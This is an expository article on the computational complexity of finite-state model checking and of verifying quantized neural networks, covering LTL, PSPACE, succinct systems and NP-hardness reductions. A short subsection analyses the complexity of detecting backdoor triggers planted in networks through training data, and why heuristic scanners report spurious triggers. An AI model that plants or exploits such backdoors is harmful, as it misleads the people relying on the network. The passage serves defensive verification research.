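# PSPACE-completeness of finite-state model checking and the verification of quantized neural networks

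## Finite-state model checking, quantized networks and what a complexity ceiling means

Model checking is a way of deciding by computer whether a system with finitely many states has a stated property. The system may be a circuit, a communication protocol or a lift controller, and the property may be that the lift's doors never open between floors. Amir Pnueli introduced temporal logic to computer science as a language for such properties. In the early 1980s Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson, and independently Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis, developed automatic procedures for checking them. Complexity theorists soon showed that most versions of the problem are PSPACE-complete, which means, roughly, that a modest amount of memory always suffices and that nobody knows how to avoid exponential running time in the worst case.

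A quantized neural network stores its weights, inputs and intermediate values in a finite number format, often 8 bits per number or fewer, so that it takes less memory and runs on simpler hardware. Because these bits can take only finitely many values, the network is a finite object in the same sense as a circuit. Whether verifying it is PSPACE-complete, as finite-state model checking is, depends on the architecture. For ordinary feed-forward networks, PSPACE is a loose upper bound, since finding a counterexample is NP-complete. For networks with some equivalent of time or unbounded structure, verification is PSPACE-complete. For transformers that read inputs of unbounded length, it exceeds PSPACE.

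### Finite-state systems and temporal logic

A finite-state system consists of a finite set of states, at least one initial state, and a relation that specifies which states can follow which. Each state is labelled with the basic facts that hold in it, and the resulting graph is called a Kripke structure. For example, a pump might have three states: *off*, *on* and *jammed*. When the pump is off, it can stay off or switch on. When it is on, it can stay on, switch off or jam, and once jammed it stays jammed.

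A safety property excludes certain states, and a system is safe if no path from an initial state leads to one of them. "The pump never jams" is a safety property, which fails here because the path *off*, *on*, *jammed* exists. Checking safety is therefore a graph reachability problem, and if the system is unsafe, the check produces a path to a bad state that an engineer can inspect. The search can run forwards from the initial states or backwards from the bad ones, with the same result.

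Other requirements have no single bad state. Suppose the pump must eventually go off whenever it is on. No finite stretch of behaviour violates this. The violation is an infinite path on which the pump runs for ever. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, covers both kinds of requirement. An LTL formula is true or false at a position on an infinite path, and besides "and", "or" and "not" it has operators that look ahead:

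- X p ("next") is true if p holds at the following position.
- F p ("eventually") is true if p holds now or at some later position.
- p U q ("until") is true if q holds now or later, and p holds at every position before that.

G p ("always p") abbreviates "not eventually not p". The two requirements on the pump are then G ¬jammed and G(on → F off).

The logic has two decision problems. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether any path makes a formula true. Model checking, or truth in a finite structure, is the problem of deciding whether some path through a given system makes it true. Engineers usually want to know whether all paths do, but Demri and Schnoebelen (2002) point out in *The Complexity of Propositional Linear Temporal Logics in Simple Cases* that the "some path" and "all paths" versions are dual. Every path satisfies a formula exactly when no path satisfies its negation,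 so results about one version carry over to the other with yes and no exchanged.

### Complexity classes and their typical problems

Complexity theory classifies decision problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the written input. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those whose yes-answers have short proofs checkable in polynomial time. The standard example is 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause in a conjunction of three-literal clauses, such as (x ∨ y ∨ ¬z) ∧ (¬x ∨ z ∨ w). A satisfying assignment serves as the short proof, since it is easy to check even though it may be hard to find. coNP contains the problems whose no-answers have such proofs.

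PSPACE contains the problems solvable in polynomial memory, with no limit on time. Its standard example is TQBF, the truth of quantified Boolean formulas, in which every variable is bound by "for all" or "there exists". For example, ∀x ∃y (x ≠ y) is true because y can be chosen after x, while ∃y ∀x (x ≠ y) is false because y must be chosen first. To evaluate such a formula, an algorithm sets the first variable to 0, evaluates the rest, stores the one-bit result, and reuses the same memory for the value 1. With n variables, it may go through all $2^n$ assignments, but it holds only one at a time, so it needs only polynomial memory.

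The classes above PSPACE include EXPTIME (exponential time), NEXPTIME (nondeterministic exponential time) and EXPSPACE (exponential memory). In NEXPTIME, yes-answers have exponentially long proofs that can be checked in time exponential in the input size. A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. 3SAT is NP-complete and TQBF is PSPACE-complete.

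In the basic verification problem for neural networks, we are given a network and conditions on its inputs and outputs, and must decide whether some allowed input gives a forbidden output. Certification is the complementary task of proving that no allowed input does. If we can run the network in polynomial time, a bad input is a short proof of "yes", so verification is in NP and certification is in coNP. If either problem is in PSPACE, so is the other, because a deterministic algorithm with polynomial memory can reverse its final answer.

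### Sistla and Clarke's theorems

*The complexity of propositional linear temporal logics* (Sistla and Clarke, 1985), the full version of work announced in 1982, gives the standard complexity results for linear temporal logic. Satisfiability and truth in a finite structure are both NP-complete when "eventually" is the only temporal operator, and both become PSPACE-complete with "eventually" and "next" together or with "until" alone.

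A reduction from 3SAT shows where the NP-hardness comes from. Given a 3SAT formula, the reduction builds a graph that is a chain of forks, one for each variable. One branch of each fork stands for "true" and the other for "false", and the branches meet again before the next fork. Each branch is labeled with the clauses that its choice satisfies. A path through the chain is then a truth assignment, and the LTL formula F c₁ ∧ F c₂ ∧ … ∧ F cₘ holds on some path exactly when a single assignment satisfies all m clauses. The graph is small and has no loops except at its end. The problem is hard because one path must satisfy every F cᵢ, even though each is easy to satisfy alone.

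Adding "next" raises the complexity to PSPACE because it lets a formula measure distances along the path. For a computer with m memory cells, the system can be a small graph that only supplies the possible sequences of cell contents, leaving the formula to encode the computer's rules. A path through the graph reads as a series of memory snapshots, each m symbols long. A formula with m nested "next" operators can relate each symbol to the one m positions later, which gives the contents of the same cell after one step of the computation. It can therefore require that every snapshot follow from the previous one by the computer's rules and that the computation eventually accept. This formula has polynomial length and is true on some path exactly when the computation accepts.

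Bauland, Schneider and colleagues showed in *The Complexity of Generalized Satisfiability for Linear Temporal Logic* that satisfiability drops to NP when "next" is the only temporal operator, because the truth of such a formula depends on only a fixed number of steps. Demri and Schnoebelen showed that model checking with "eventually" and "next" stays PSPACE-complete even when formulas may mention only one basic fact, and that two basic facts are enough for PSPACE-completeness with a restricted form of "until".

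### Two sources of PSPACE

In Sistla and Clarke's setting, the system is a graph written out state by state. Lichtenstein and Pnueli observed in 1985 that the running time is then exponential only in the length of the formula. The lecture slides *Complexity and correctness* give the bound as the size of the system times 2 to the power of the formula's length. For a system of a million states, this is about a billion steps with a formula of length 10 and about $10^{18}$ with one of length 40. If the formula is fixed and short, as it is for "never reach a bad state", the running time is linear in the size of the graph.

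That is good news for graphs small enough to write down, but hardly anybody describes a real system state by state. The usual description is a program or a circuit, and the graph it represents can be exponentially larger. *Safety Model Checking with Complementary Approximations* (2016) gives the standard formal version, a Boolean transition system. It consists of a set of Boolean variables, whose truth assignments are the states; a formula that picks out the initial states; and a formula over two copies of the variables that is true when the second copy is a possible successor of the first. A system in this form is called a succinct transition system because n variables can represent up to $2^n$ states.

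Galperin and Wigderson examined what happens to ordinary graph problems under such descriptions in *Succinct representations of graphs* (1983). They found a large class of graph properties for which the succinct version is NP-hard, and they found no nontrivial property that stayed solvable in polynomial time. Even the question whether a graph has any edge at all becomes hard, as *A Survey of the Complexity of Succinctly Encoded Problems* (2016) shows with a two-line reduction: let a circuit draw an edge from one special vertex to vertex y whenever y satisfies a given Boolean formula, and an edge exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Problems that were already hard move up too, and 3SAT with a succinctly described formula is NEXPTIME-complete. (The survey's abstract calls connectedness NP-complete for succinct graphs. That is too low, since connectedness is PSPACE-complete in this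 form.)

Safety checking is a graph reachability problem. A nondeterministic algorithm can decide reachability in logarithmic memory when the graph is written out in full, but the problem is PSPACE-complete when the graph is described succinctly. PSPACE-completeness can therefore arise from a long formula over a small explicit graph or from a very short safety property over a succinct system, and these two sources are largely unrelated.

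*Complexity Results for Model Checking* (Cheng, 1995) extended the comparison from reachability to temporal logic. In the table below, the older results for explicit graphs come from Sistla and Clarke's paper and a 1986 paper they wrote with Emerson. Cheng added the results for compact descriptions. His example is a K-bounded Petri net, a diagram of n places that each hold at most K tokens, which can have up to $(K+1)^n$ states.

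| Formulas allowed | Graph written out state by state | K-bounded Petri net |
|---|---|---|
| CTL, a logic that quantifies over the branches leaving each state | P | PSPACE-complete |
| LTL with "eventually" only | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| LTL with "next", "until" and "since" | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The choice of logic affects the complexity a good deal in the middle column but not at all in the right-hand one, because once the description is succinct, reachability alone is already as hard as full LTL. The right-hand column is the relevant one for neural networks, since the usual requirements on them are simple, such as "the output stays in this range".

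### A 64-bit counter, and why memory suffices

The simplest succinct system is a binary counter. It has n bits, starts at zero, and adds one at each step. Bit i flips when all the lower bits are 1, and a circuit with about two gates per bit computes this. For n = 64, about 128 gates describe a graph with $2^{64}$ states, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A program that visited a billion states a second would need about 580 years to get from all zeros to all ones. A list of the states visited would fill nearly 150 million terabytes, although a single state fits in 64 bits.

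An algorithm that is allowed to guess can find out whether a bad state is reachable while storing at most two states and a step count. It keeps the current state, guesses a next state, checks with the circuit that the step is legal, then discards the old state and adds one to the count. It stops when it hits a bad state or when the count reaches $2^n$, the number of states, because a longer path must repeat a state and could have been shorter. Two states and a count take 3n bits, which is 192 bits for the 64-bit counter, even though the path may have 1.8 × 10¹⁹ steps.

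Cheng's algorithm for full LTL extends the same idea to infinite paths. If any path satisfies the formula, so does one with a finite beginning followed by a loop that repeats forever, where both parts are at most exponentially long in the size of the description and the formula. The algorithm guesses this path one state at a time, together with the set of subformulas true at each state. It uses a counter with polynomially many bits to decide when to stop.

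Real computers do not guess, and trying every guess in turn would seem to require a record of the choices made so far, which is exponentially long. Savitch's theorem removes the problem. Write $R_k(x,y)$ for "y is reachable from x in at most $2^k$ steps". Such a path has a midpoint, so

$$R_k(x,y)\iff \exists z\,\bigl(R_{k-1}(x,z)\wedge R_{k-1}(z,y)\bigr).$$

A deterministic procedure can try every z, test the first half, and then test the second half in the same memory. The recursion is n levels deep and each level stores three states, so the total is about 3n² bits, or 1.5 kilobytes for the 64-bit counter. In general, a guessing algorithm with memory s becomes a deterministic one with memory of the order of s², and the square of a polynomial is still a polynomial. The procedure is impractical because it may make $2^{4160}$ elementary checks for n = 64, but its existence still proves the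 upper bound on memory.

The recursion also reduces reachability to TQBF. Written directly, the formula for $R_k$ contains two copies of $R_{k-1}$, so its length doubles at every level. A universal quantifier avoids this if $R_k(x,y)$ is written as "there is a z such that, for all pairs (u,v) equal to (x,z) or (z,y), $R_{k-1}(u,v)$ holds". Each level then contains only one copy, and the whole formula has polynomial length. In the other direction, any computation in polynomial memory is itself a succinct transition system. A state is the full contents of the memory, a small circuit checks whether one state follows from another, and the computation accepts exactly when an accepting state is reachable. Succinct reachability is therefore PSPACE-hard as well as solvable in PSPACE.

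### Exponentially many states are not enough

A short description and an exponential number of states do not by themselves make a system PSPACE-hard to check, as *The complexity gap in the static analysis of cache accesses* (Monniaux, 2022) shows for the problem of predicting what a processor's cache holds. A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps recently used data close to the processor, and a replacement policy decides what to evict when it is full. The problem is to decide whether some run of a program can reach a given point with a given block of data in the cache. If the cache contents are treated as a vector of bits, this becomes reachability in a succinct system, which is solvable in PSPACE.

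Monniaux reports that he and Touzeau had earlier proved the problem NP-complete for four common policies when the program has no loops. With loops, it becomes PSPACE-complete for three of them, though for one of these the proof covers only a cache that starts empty. It stays NP-complete for the fourth policy, which evicts the least recently used block, because any run leading to the point in question can be compressed into one of polynomial length that visits the same edges of the program, and this short run serves as the NP certificate.

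The NP and PSPACE cases here differ in the length of the shortest witness. In a system without loops every run is short, but with loops the shortest witness may be exponentially long, as it is for the counter, unless some special feature of the system allows a shortcut. The same difference applies to neural networks, because feed-forward networks have no loops and recurrent ones do.

PSPACE is not a ceiling for every verification problem either. When Monniaux adds procedure calls to the programs, the problem becomes EXPTIME-complete for the three harder policies. A recursive procedure needs a stack to track unfinished calls, and because the stack has no fixed height, the system is no longer finite-state. For the least-recently-used policy, the problem remains NP-complete even with procedure calls.

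### What a quantized layer computes

In the textbook definition, a neural network is a sequence of layers that compute with exact arithmetic. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function f that map an input vector x to f(Ax + b). Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies the activation function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

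A quantized layer puts two steps between the sum and the activation. With $a_{ij}$ for the weights and $c_i$ for the bias of neuron i,

$$y_i=\mathrm{act}\Bigl(\mathrm{clip}\bigl(\mathrm{round}\bigl(c_i+\textstyle\sum_j a_{ij}x_j\bigr)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

Rounding moves the sum to the nearest number the format can represent, and clipping replaces anything beyond the largest or smallest representable number with that extreme. For example, a fixed-point format with a bit-width of 8 uses 8 bits for each number. If 4 of them come after the binary point, the numbers run from −8 to 7.9375 in steps of 0.0625. A sum of 3.17 becomes 3.1875, and a sum of 9.4 becomes 7.9375. Some formats round after every multiplication, and some let an overflowing number wrap around to the other end of the range instead of clipping it. Each variant computes a slightly different function, so a proof about one may not hold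 for another. If the activation function can produce values the format can't represent, as the S-shaped sigmoid does, the layer has to round again after applying it.

These steps can change what is true of a network. Bollig's first example is a small ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers:

$$\max(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2).$$

In exact arithmetic the output is never smaller than x₁. This can fail when the same network runs on 4-bit integers, which range from −8 to 7. If x₁ = 7 and x₂ = −8, the first neuron's sum is 15, which clips to 7. The second neuron yields 0. The third neuron's sum is 8, which also clips to 7. The output is 7 + 0 − 7 = 0, although the larger input is 7. Of the 256 possible inputs, 35 give an output smaller than x₁. Every weight is exactly representable and no value needs rounding, so clipping alone causes the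 failure.

One can try every input when there are only 256, but a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels at 8 bits each has about $10^{1888}$ possible values, far too many to try. The network is still a succinct transition system, however. Each state consists of the current layer and the values of its neurons, and the weights determine the transitions. A layer of 100 neurons at 8 bits has $2^{800}$ possible states, but each fits in 100 bytes. Reachability in such a system can be decided in polynomial memory, which gives a PSPACE upper bound for the verification problem. This bound may not be tight, because a run of a feed-forward network ends after one step per layer.

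### Unary and binary encoding

Complexity is a function of input length, so it depends on how the input is written. The number 1,000 takes 1,000 symbols in unary (a row of 1,000 strokes) and 10 in binary. An algorithm that takes n steps for the parameter n runs in linear time if n is written in unary, but in exponential time if n is written in binary, because each additional binary digit doubles the number of steps.

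Two theorems can correctly assign different complexity classes to what looks like the same problem if they encode its numbers differently. Papers often specify the encoding in a footnote. Monniaux's results, for example, assume a unary encoding of the number of blocks that a cache can hold, while Bollig writes rational weights as a numerator and a denominator in binary. For quantized networks, the important parameter is the bit-width. If it is encoded in unary or fixed at, say, 8 bits, a single number in the network is never longer than the problem's description. If the description gives the bit-width in binary, ten symbols can specify numbers of 1,000 bits, and twenty symbols can specify numbers of a million bits. A single state of the network may then be exponentially longer than the description, so the argument that a state fits in polynomial memory no longer applies as it stands.

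### Three readings of "ceiling"

Calling PSPACE the ceiling for a verification problem can mean quite different things. One meaning is that the problem is in PSPACE, so some algorithm always solves it in polynomial memory. This upper bound is usually easy to prove for quantized networks, but it leaves open whether a much more efficient algorithm exists.

A complexity ceiling can also mean a limit on every possible method. If the problem is PSPACE-hard and P ≠ PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm decides every instance correctly. This lower bound concerns the worst case and applies only to methods that are sound, meaning that they never call an unsafe network safe, and complete, meaning that they always reach an answer. It does not apply to methods that may reply "unknown". Monniaux notes that a program that answers "unknown" to every request is both sound and fast, so he has to require exact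 answers for his complexity results to be meaningful. Useful incomplete methods decide some instances and reply "unknown" to others.

In the remaining, practical sense, the ceiling is the size at which existing tools run out of time, and neither of the formal bounds determines it. Demri and Schnoebelen begin their paper by observing that research groups have built LTL model checkers and used them successfully despite PSPACE-completeness. The usual explanation is that the difficulty comes only from the formula, and that formulas in practice are simple, with temporal operators seldom nested more than two or three deep. Their analysis shows that this explanation is incomplete. The problem drops to NP-complete with no nesting, but satisfiability with "eventually" and "next" is already PSPACE-hard with two levels of nesting.

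Some succinct systems are also easy to verify. If the 64-bit counter instead adds two at each step and the bad states are the odd numbers, we can prove it safe without visiting all $2^{63}$ reachable states. The counter starts at zero, which is even, and checking the transition rule for a single step shows that adding two keeps an even number even. Practical model checkers look for arguments of this kind. The theorems guarantee only that, unless P = PSPACE, no search for such arguments will succeed quickly on every system.

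A complexity class describes a family of problems of growing size, so it implies nothing definite about one given network. Once a trained classifier's weights and specification are fixed, the answer is either "safe" or "unsafe", and one of two trivial programs prints it correctly, but it is difficult to know which one. A hardness proof constructs special networks that encode a 3SAT formula or the memory of a computer, and a network trained to read road signs may look nothing like them. Such a network may equally well be too large for any tool to verify, even where the general problem is only NP-complete.

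Finally, PSPACE-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P ≠ PSPACE. Nearly everyone in the field believes this, but nobody has proved it. A proof that P ≠ NP would be enough, since P lies inside NP and NP inside PSPACE. NP is known to be strictly smaller than NEXPTIME, and PSPACE strictly smaller than EXPSPACE, so a verification problem that is hard for NEXPTIME or EXPSPACE has no polynomial-time algorithm even if P = PSPACE.

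## Feed-forward networks with a fixed number format

A feed-forward network passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers once. In the simplest verification problem for quantized networks, the number format is fixed in advance. For example, every weight and bias might be an 8-bit fixed-point number. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that this problem is NP-complete, and that it stays NP-complete when the specification can refer to individual bits.

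### The decision problem

An instance consists of a quantized network, a condition on its inputs and a condition describing the forbidden outputs, so the answer "yes" means that the network is unsafe. The numbers in a violating input must also be in the fixed format.

In a linear specification, the input and output conditions are both conjunctions of linear inequalities. For a network that reads road signs, the input condition might keep every pixel within 3 grey levels of a photograph of a stop sign, and the output condition might be that "speed limit" scores at least as high as "stop". With ten classes, a full robustness check needs nine instances, one for each wrong class, because a conjunction cannot express that at least one of the nine scores as high as "stop".

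A bit-vector specification is built from equations between terms that combine numbers bit by bit with AND, OR and NOT. For example, it can require an integer output to be even by requiring its last bit to be 0. Linear inequalities cannot express this requirement because their solutions form a convex set. If 2 and 4 satisfy them, so does 3.

The size of an instance is the number of bits needed to write the weights, the biases and the specification. The number format may differ between instances, but each weight takes up the full bit-width, so an instance is at least as long as its bit-width. The bit-width is therefore in effect written in unary. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* that bit-vector specifications make verification PSPACE-hard, but that result depends on a bit-width written in binary.

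### Guess, run, check

The proof that the problem is in NP has four steps:

1. Guess an input x.
2. Check that x meets the input condition.
3. Run the network on x, with the format's own rounding and clipping.
4. Check that the output meets the output condition.

For a classifier with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 neurons and 10 outputs, all at 8 bits, the guessed input takes up 784 bytes. Running the network takes 79,400 multiplications and about as many additions, which a laptop finishes in well under a second. Checking a linear specification takes a few more sums. Checking a bit-vector specification takes time proportional to the bit-width times the length of the formula, so bit-level conditions add little to the running time.

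The argument only requires running the network, so it works for fixed-point and floating-point formats, for clipping and wrap-around, and for any activation function that a computer can evaluate quickly in the format. Every input to a quantized network has a short description, whereas in exact arithmetic one would first have to prove that an unsafe network always has a violating input with a short description. Sälzer and Lange (2022) found in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that an earlier, widely cited proof had skipped this step.

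### Layers in place of time

The reachability algorithm for the 64-bit counter had to keep a step count because a path through the counter's states can have about $2^{64}$ steps. Verifying a feed-forward network requires no such search through time, because the network takes one step per layer and its description contains every layer in full.

Hardware engineers use a similar technique called bounded model checking. They choose a bound k, write out k copies of the transition formula, and use a SAT solver to check whether the result describes a path of at most k steps to a bad state. When all k copies are written out, the problem is in NP, because the path is a short witness. A feed-forward network is already unrolled in this way, except that each layer has its own weights. A 50-layer network runs for 50 steps, whereas unrolling the counter as far as its all-ones state would take about 1.8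 × 10¹⁹ copies of its 128 gates.

Sälzer and Lange make the same comparison with ordinary programs, where reachability depends on how long a path has to be. In a network, the number of layers fixes the path length, and the difficulty lies in the range of values each layer can take. As with Monniaux's loop-free programs, a huge number of states does not make the problem PSPACE-hard when every run is short.

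### Logic gates in three bits

To prove NP-hardness, we translate a 3SAT formula into a network that outputs 1 exactly when its input is a satisfying assignment. With 0 for "false" and 1 for "true", the gates are

$$\mathrm{NOT}\,x = 1-x,\qquad \mathrm{AND}(x,y)=\mathrm{relu}(x+y-1),\qquad \mathrm{OR}(x,y,z)=1-\mathrm{relu}(1-x-y-z).$$

The AND gate works because x + y − 1 is 1 when both inputs are 1, and otherwise is 0 or −1, which ReLU turns into 0. In the OR gate, the inner ReLU outputs 1 only when all three inputs are 0.

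Sälzer and Lange illustrate their version of the reduction with a formula of four variables and three clauses. With the variables renamed, it is

$$(a\vee b\vee c)\wedge(\neg a\vee b\vee\neg c)\wedge(\neg b\vee c\vee d).$$

Substituting 1 − x for each negated variable x gives one neuron per clause, which outputs 1 when the input violates that clause:

$$h_1=\mathrm{relu}(1-a-b-c),\quad h_2=\mathrm{relu}(a-b+c-1),\quad h_3=\mathrm{relu}(b-c-d).$$

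The second layer computes p = relu(1 − h₁ − h₂), which is the AND of the first two clauses, and q = relu(1 − h₃), which passes on the truth value of the third. The output neuron is y = relu(p + q − 1). The whole network has six neurons in three layers, and four of its 16 possible inputs give these values:

| a, b, c, d | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | p | q | y | Violated clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
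| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | first |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | second |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | third |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |

If the input condition is that each input lies between 0 and 1, and the forbidden output is y = 1, this network is unsafe because the formula is satisfiable. The input 0, 1, 0, 1 is a counterexample.

The same construction works for every 3SAT formula. A formula with 1,000 clauses gives 1,000 clause neurons in the first layer, and each later layer combines truth values in pairs until one remains, for a total of 2,001 neurons in 11 layers. The weights are all −1, 0 or 1, and every sum and partial sum stays between −3 and 3. A 3-bit integer format, which runs from −4 to 3, therefore computes every value exactly. Alsmann and colleagues use a single AND gate that adds up all the clauses at once, so their format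 needs about log n integer bits for n clauses. Combining the clauses in pairs keeps the format at 3 bits for any n, so verification is NP-hard for one fixed 3-bit format.

In an integer format, the only values between 0 and 1 are 0 and 1 themselves. A format with fractional bits also contains values such as 0.5, which do not stand for any truth value. Sälzer and Lange exclude these with an extra gate on each input. One version for pure ReLU networks is

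$$\mathrm{relu}\bigl(\tfrac12-\mathrm{relu}(\tfrac12-x)-\mathrm{relu}(x-\tfrac12)\bigr).$$

For x between 0 and 1, this is zero only at the two ends, and the output condition requires it to be zero. (The corresponding gate in Alsmann and colleagues' paper has a misprint, which makes it reject 0 and accept 0.5.)

### Hardness without a network

If the specification can relate inputs to one another, the problem is NP-hard even for a network that copies its input to its output. The example formula has the same solutions as the inequalities a + b + c ≥ 1, a − b + c ≤ 1 and b − c − d ≤ 0, with each variable equal to 0 or 1. Solving such a system is 0–1 integer programming, which is NP-complete. If the variables can be any real numbers, linear programming solves the same inequalities in polynomial time, and one solution is a = b = c = d = 0.5. Alsmann and colleagues use this contrast to explain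 why quantization does not make verification easier.

Robustness specifications usually limit each pixel separately, though, and a separate range for each input is easy to satisfy. The hardness must then come from the network, as it does in the gate construction. Verifying a shallow network is no easier in the worst case. If the output condition is h₁ = h₂ = h₃ = 0, the network needs only one layer, made up of the three clause neurons. Sälzer and Lange proved a similar result in exact arithmetic for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

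### Short counterexamples and long proofs

Certification is the complementary problem, so it is coNP-complete. A network built from an unsatisfiable formula never outputs 1, and certifying this means proving that the formula has no satisfying assignment.

Anyone can confirm a violation by running the network once on the violating input. A single input can't establish that a network is safe, but some safety claims have short proofs. In the example above, p and q are never more than 1, so y = relu(p + q − 1) is never more than 1 either, and the proof takes about one line per neuron. The claim that y never *equals* 1 is false for this formula. It would be true for an unsatisfiable formula, but no general method is known for proving it briefly.

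*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) represents such a proof as a tree for ReLU networks with unquantized weights. At each branching, the verifier picks a neuron and splits the proof into two cases, one where the neuron's sum is positive and one where it is negative. Once the signs of enough sums are fixed, the remaining constraints are linear, and each leaf records how to combine them into a contradiction. With n neurons, the tree can have $2^n$ leaves in the worst case.

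The paper tests this on 45 small networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Of 180 queries, 113 were found safe, and their proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, an average of about 13,000 each. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, so the worst case would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ leaves. Real proofs can therefore be far smaller than the bound, but they are still large. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) reduced proof size by 37 to 82 percent on average by deleting intermediate results that the final argument never uses. Such reductions make proofs easier to store and check, but they do not turn exponential growth into polynomial growth.

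A proof format in which every safe network has a polynomial-size proof that can be checked in polynomial time exists if and only if NP equals coNP, which is a famous open question. Such a format would put certification in NP, and since certification is coNP-complete, NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP equals coNP, then certification is in NP, so such a format exists. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ. If they do, then for any format whose proofs can be checked in polynomial time, no polynomial in the size of the network bounds the length of the shortest proof for every safe network.

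A PSPACE upper bound does not reflect this difference, because PSPACE is closed under complement and the bound applies equally to finding a counterexample and to certifying that none exists. The bound is correct but loose for both. If finding a counterexample were PSPACE-complete, NP would equal PSPACE and therefore also coNP.

### Richer guarantees

With a fixed format, the complexity of a guarantee depends mostly on how it quantifies over inputs. Ordinary safety has a single "for all". Other questions about the same networks reach further up towards PSPACE, and one kind reaches it:

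| Question | Form | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Does some allowed input give a forbidden output? | ∃x | NP-complete |
| Are all allowed inputs safe? Is the network monotone? | ∀x, or ∀x ∀x′ | coNP-complete |
| Is there a trigger that always forces a chosen class? | ∃t ∀x | Σ₂-complete |
| How many inputs give a forbidden output? | a count over x | #P-complete |
| Who wins a game in which two players set the inputs in turn? | ∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … | PSPACE-complete |

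A guarantee that compares two runs of a network is no harder to certify than ordinary safety. For example, a credit-scoring network might have to be monotone in income, meaning that a higher income never lowers the score. A counterexample is a pair of inputs, which is still short. Hardness follows from adding an input t to the gate network and outputting relu(y − t). If the formula is satisfiable, some assignment makes this output fall from 1 to 0 as t rises from 0 to 1. Otherwise, the output is always 0. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives a reduction of this kind for ReLU networks in exact arithmetic. It also proves that non-interference, the requirement that the output not depend on a secret part of the input, is coNP-complete.

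#### Backdoors

A backdoor is a weakness that an attacker plants in a network, usually through its training data. The network then assigns any image that carries a certain small patch, the trigger, to the attacker's chosen class. Checking for a backdoor means deciding whether *there exists* a trigger such that the network assigns *all* images carrying it to that class.

Wurm shows that this problem is complete for Σ₂, the class of problems that an NP algorithm can solve with an oracle that answers NP questions in a single step. Σ₂ is the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, whose first level is NP and whose k-th level allows k alternating blocks of "there exists" and "for all". Wurm restricts the trigger to finitely many values but allows any real values in the rest of the image. The 3-bit gates give the same result when everything is quantized. Let some of the formula's variables be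 the trigger and the others the rest of the image, and let the network output the target class when y = 0. A trigger works if it makes the formula false for all values of the other variables, and deciding whether such a trigger exists is a standard Σ₂-complete problem.

A complete backdoor scanner therefore needs more than polynomially many calls to a robustness verifier, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Scanners such as Neural Cleanse instead search heuristically through candidate triggers. Many treat the trigger as continuous so that they can follow gradients, and the number format matters here too. In Wurm's network, the value ½ makes a variable and its negation both count as false. A continuous search can therefore find a "trigger" in a clean network even though no allowed patch has that effect. Wurm suggests that this may explain the spurious triggers such scanners are known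 to report.

Training a robust network has the same two-quantifier form, since it means finding weights for which every small perturbation is harmless. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) place this problem one level above finding an attack in the polynomial hierarchy, and propose that this gap explains why attacks tend to beat defences.

#### Counting violations

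A network that a verifier reports as unsafe may fail on one input in a trillion or on most of them. Counting the violating inputs distinguishes these cases. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example with two inputs, each between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. Of the 10,201 possible input pairs, 8,951 (87.7 percent) violate the property. The paper's exact algorithm uses an ordinary verifier to check whether a region contains any violating inputs and whether it contains any safe ones. If it contains both, the algorithm splits the region in two and repeats the checks on each part.

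The counting problem is #P-complete, where #P is the class of problems of counting the witnesses for an instance of an NP problem. In the gate construction, each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one violating input, so the two counts are equal. The example network has 10 violating inputs, because each clause rules out 2 of the 16 assignments and no assignment violates two clauses. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*, argue that counting is #P-hard even for binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1. Their construction gives each occurrence of a variable its own input, so the counts match only if the specification forces these copies to agree.

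An exact count needs only polynomial memory, because a program can go through the inputs one at a time and keep a running total. The total takes at most 6,273 bits for 784 pixels at 8 bits each. But Seinosuke Toda proved in 1989 that one exact count is enough to decide any problem in the polynomial hierarchy in polynomial time, so counting is at least as powerful as any fixed number of alternations. Approximate counts are much easier, since a randomized algorithm can compute them with the help of an NP oracle. Baluta and colleagues used approximate counting to estimate how often a change in marital status, gender or race alone would alter the income that a binarized network predicts. Averaged over their models, such a change altered the prediction for about 19 percent of all possible inputs.

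#### Alternation without a limit

Verification becomes PSPACE-complete at a fixed bit-width when the specification may alternate between "for all" and "there exists" as many times as there are inputs. The reduction from TQBF is direct. Take a quantified Boolean formula, build the gate network for the part after the quantifiers, and put the same quantifiers in front of the requirement that y = 1:

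$$Q_1x_1\in\{0,1\}\;\;Q_2x_2\in\{0,1\}\;\cdots\;Q_nx_n\in\{0,1\}:\quad N(x_1,\dots,x_n)=1.$$

The specification holds exactly when the quantified formula is true. Three bits are enough for the gates, so none of the difficulty comes from the precision of the numbers.

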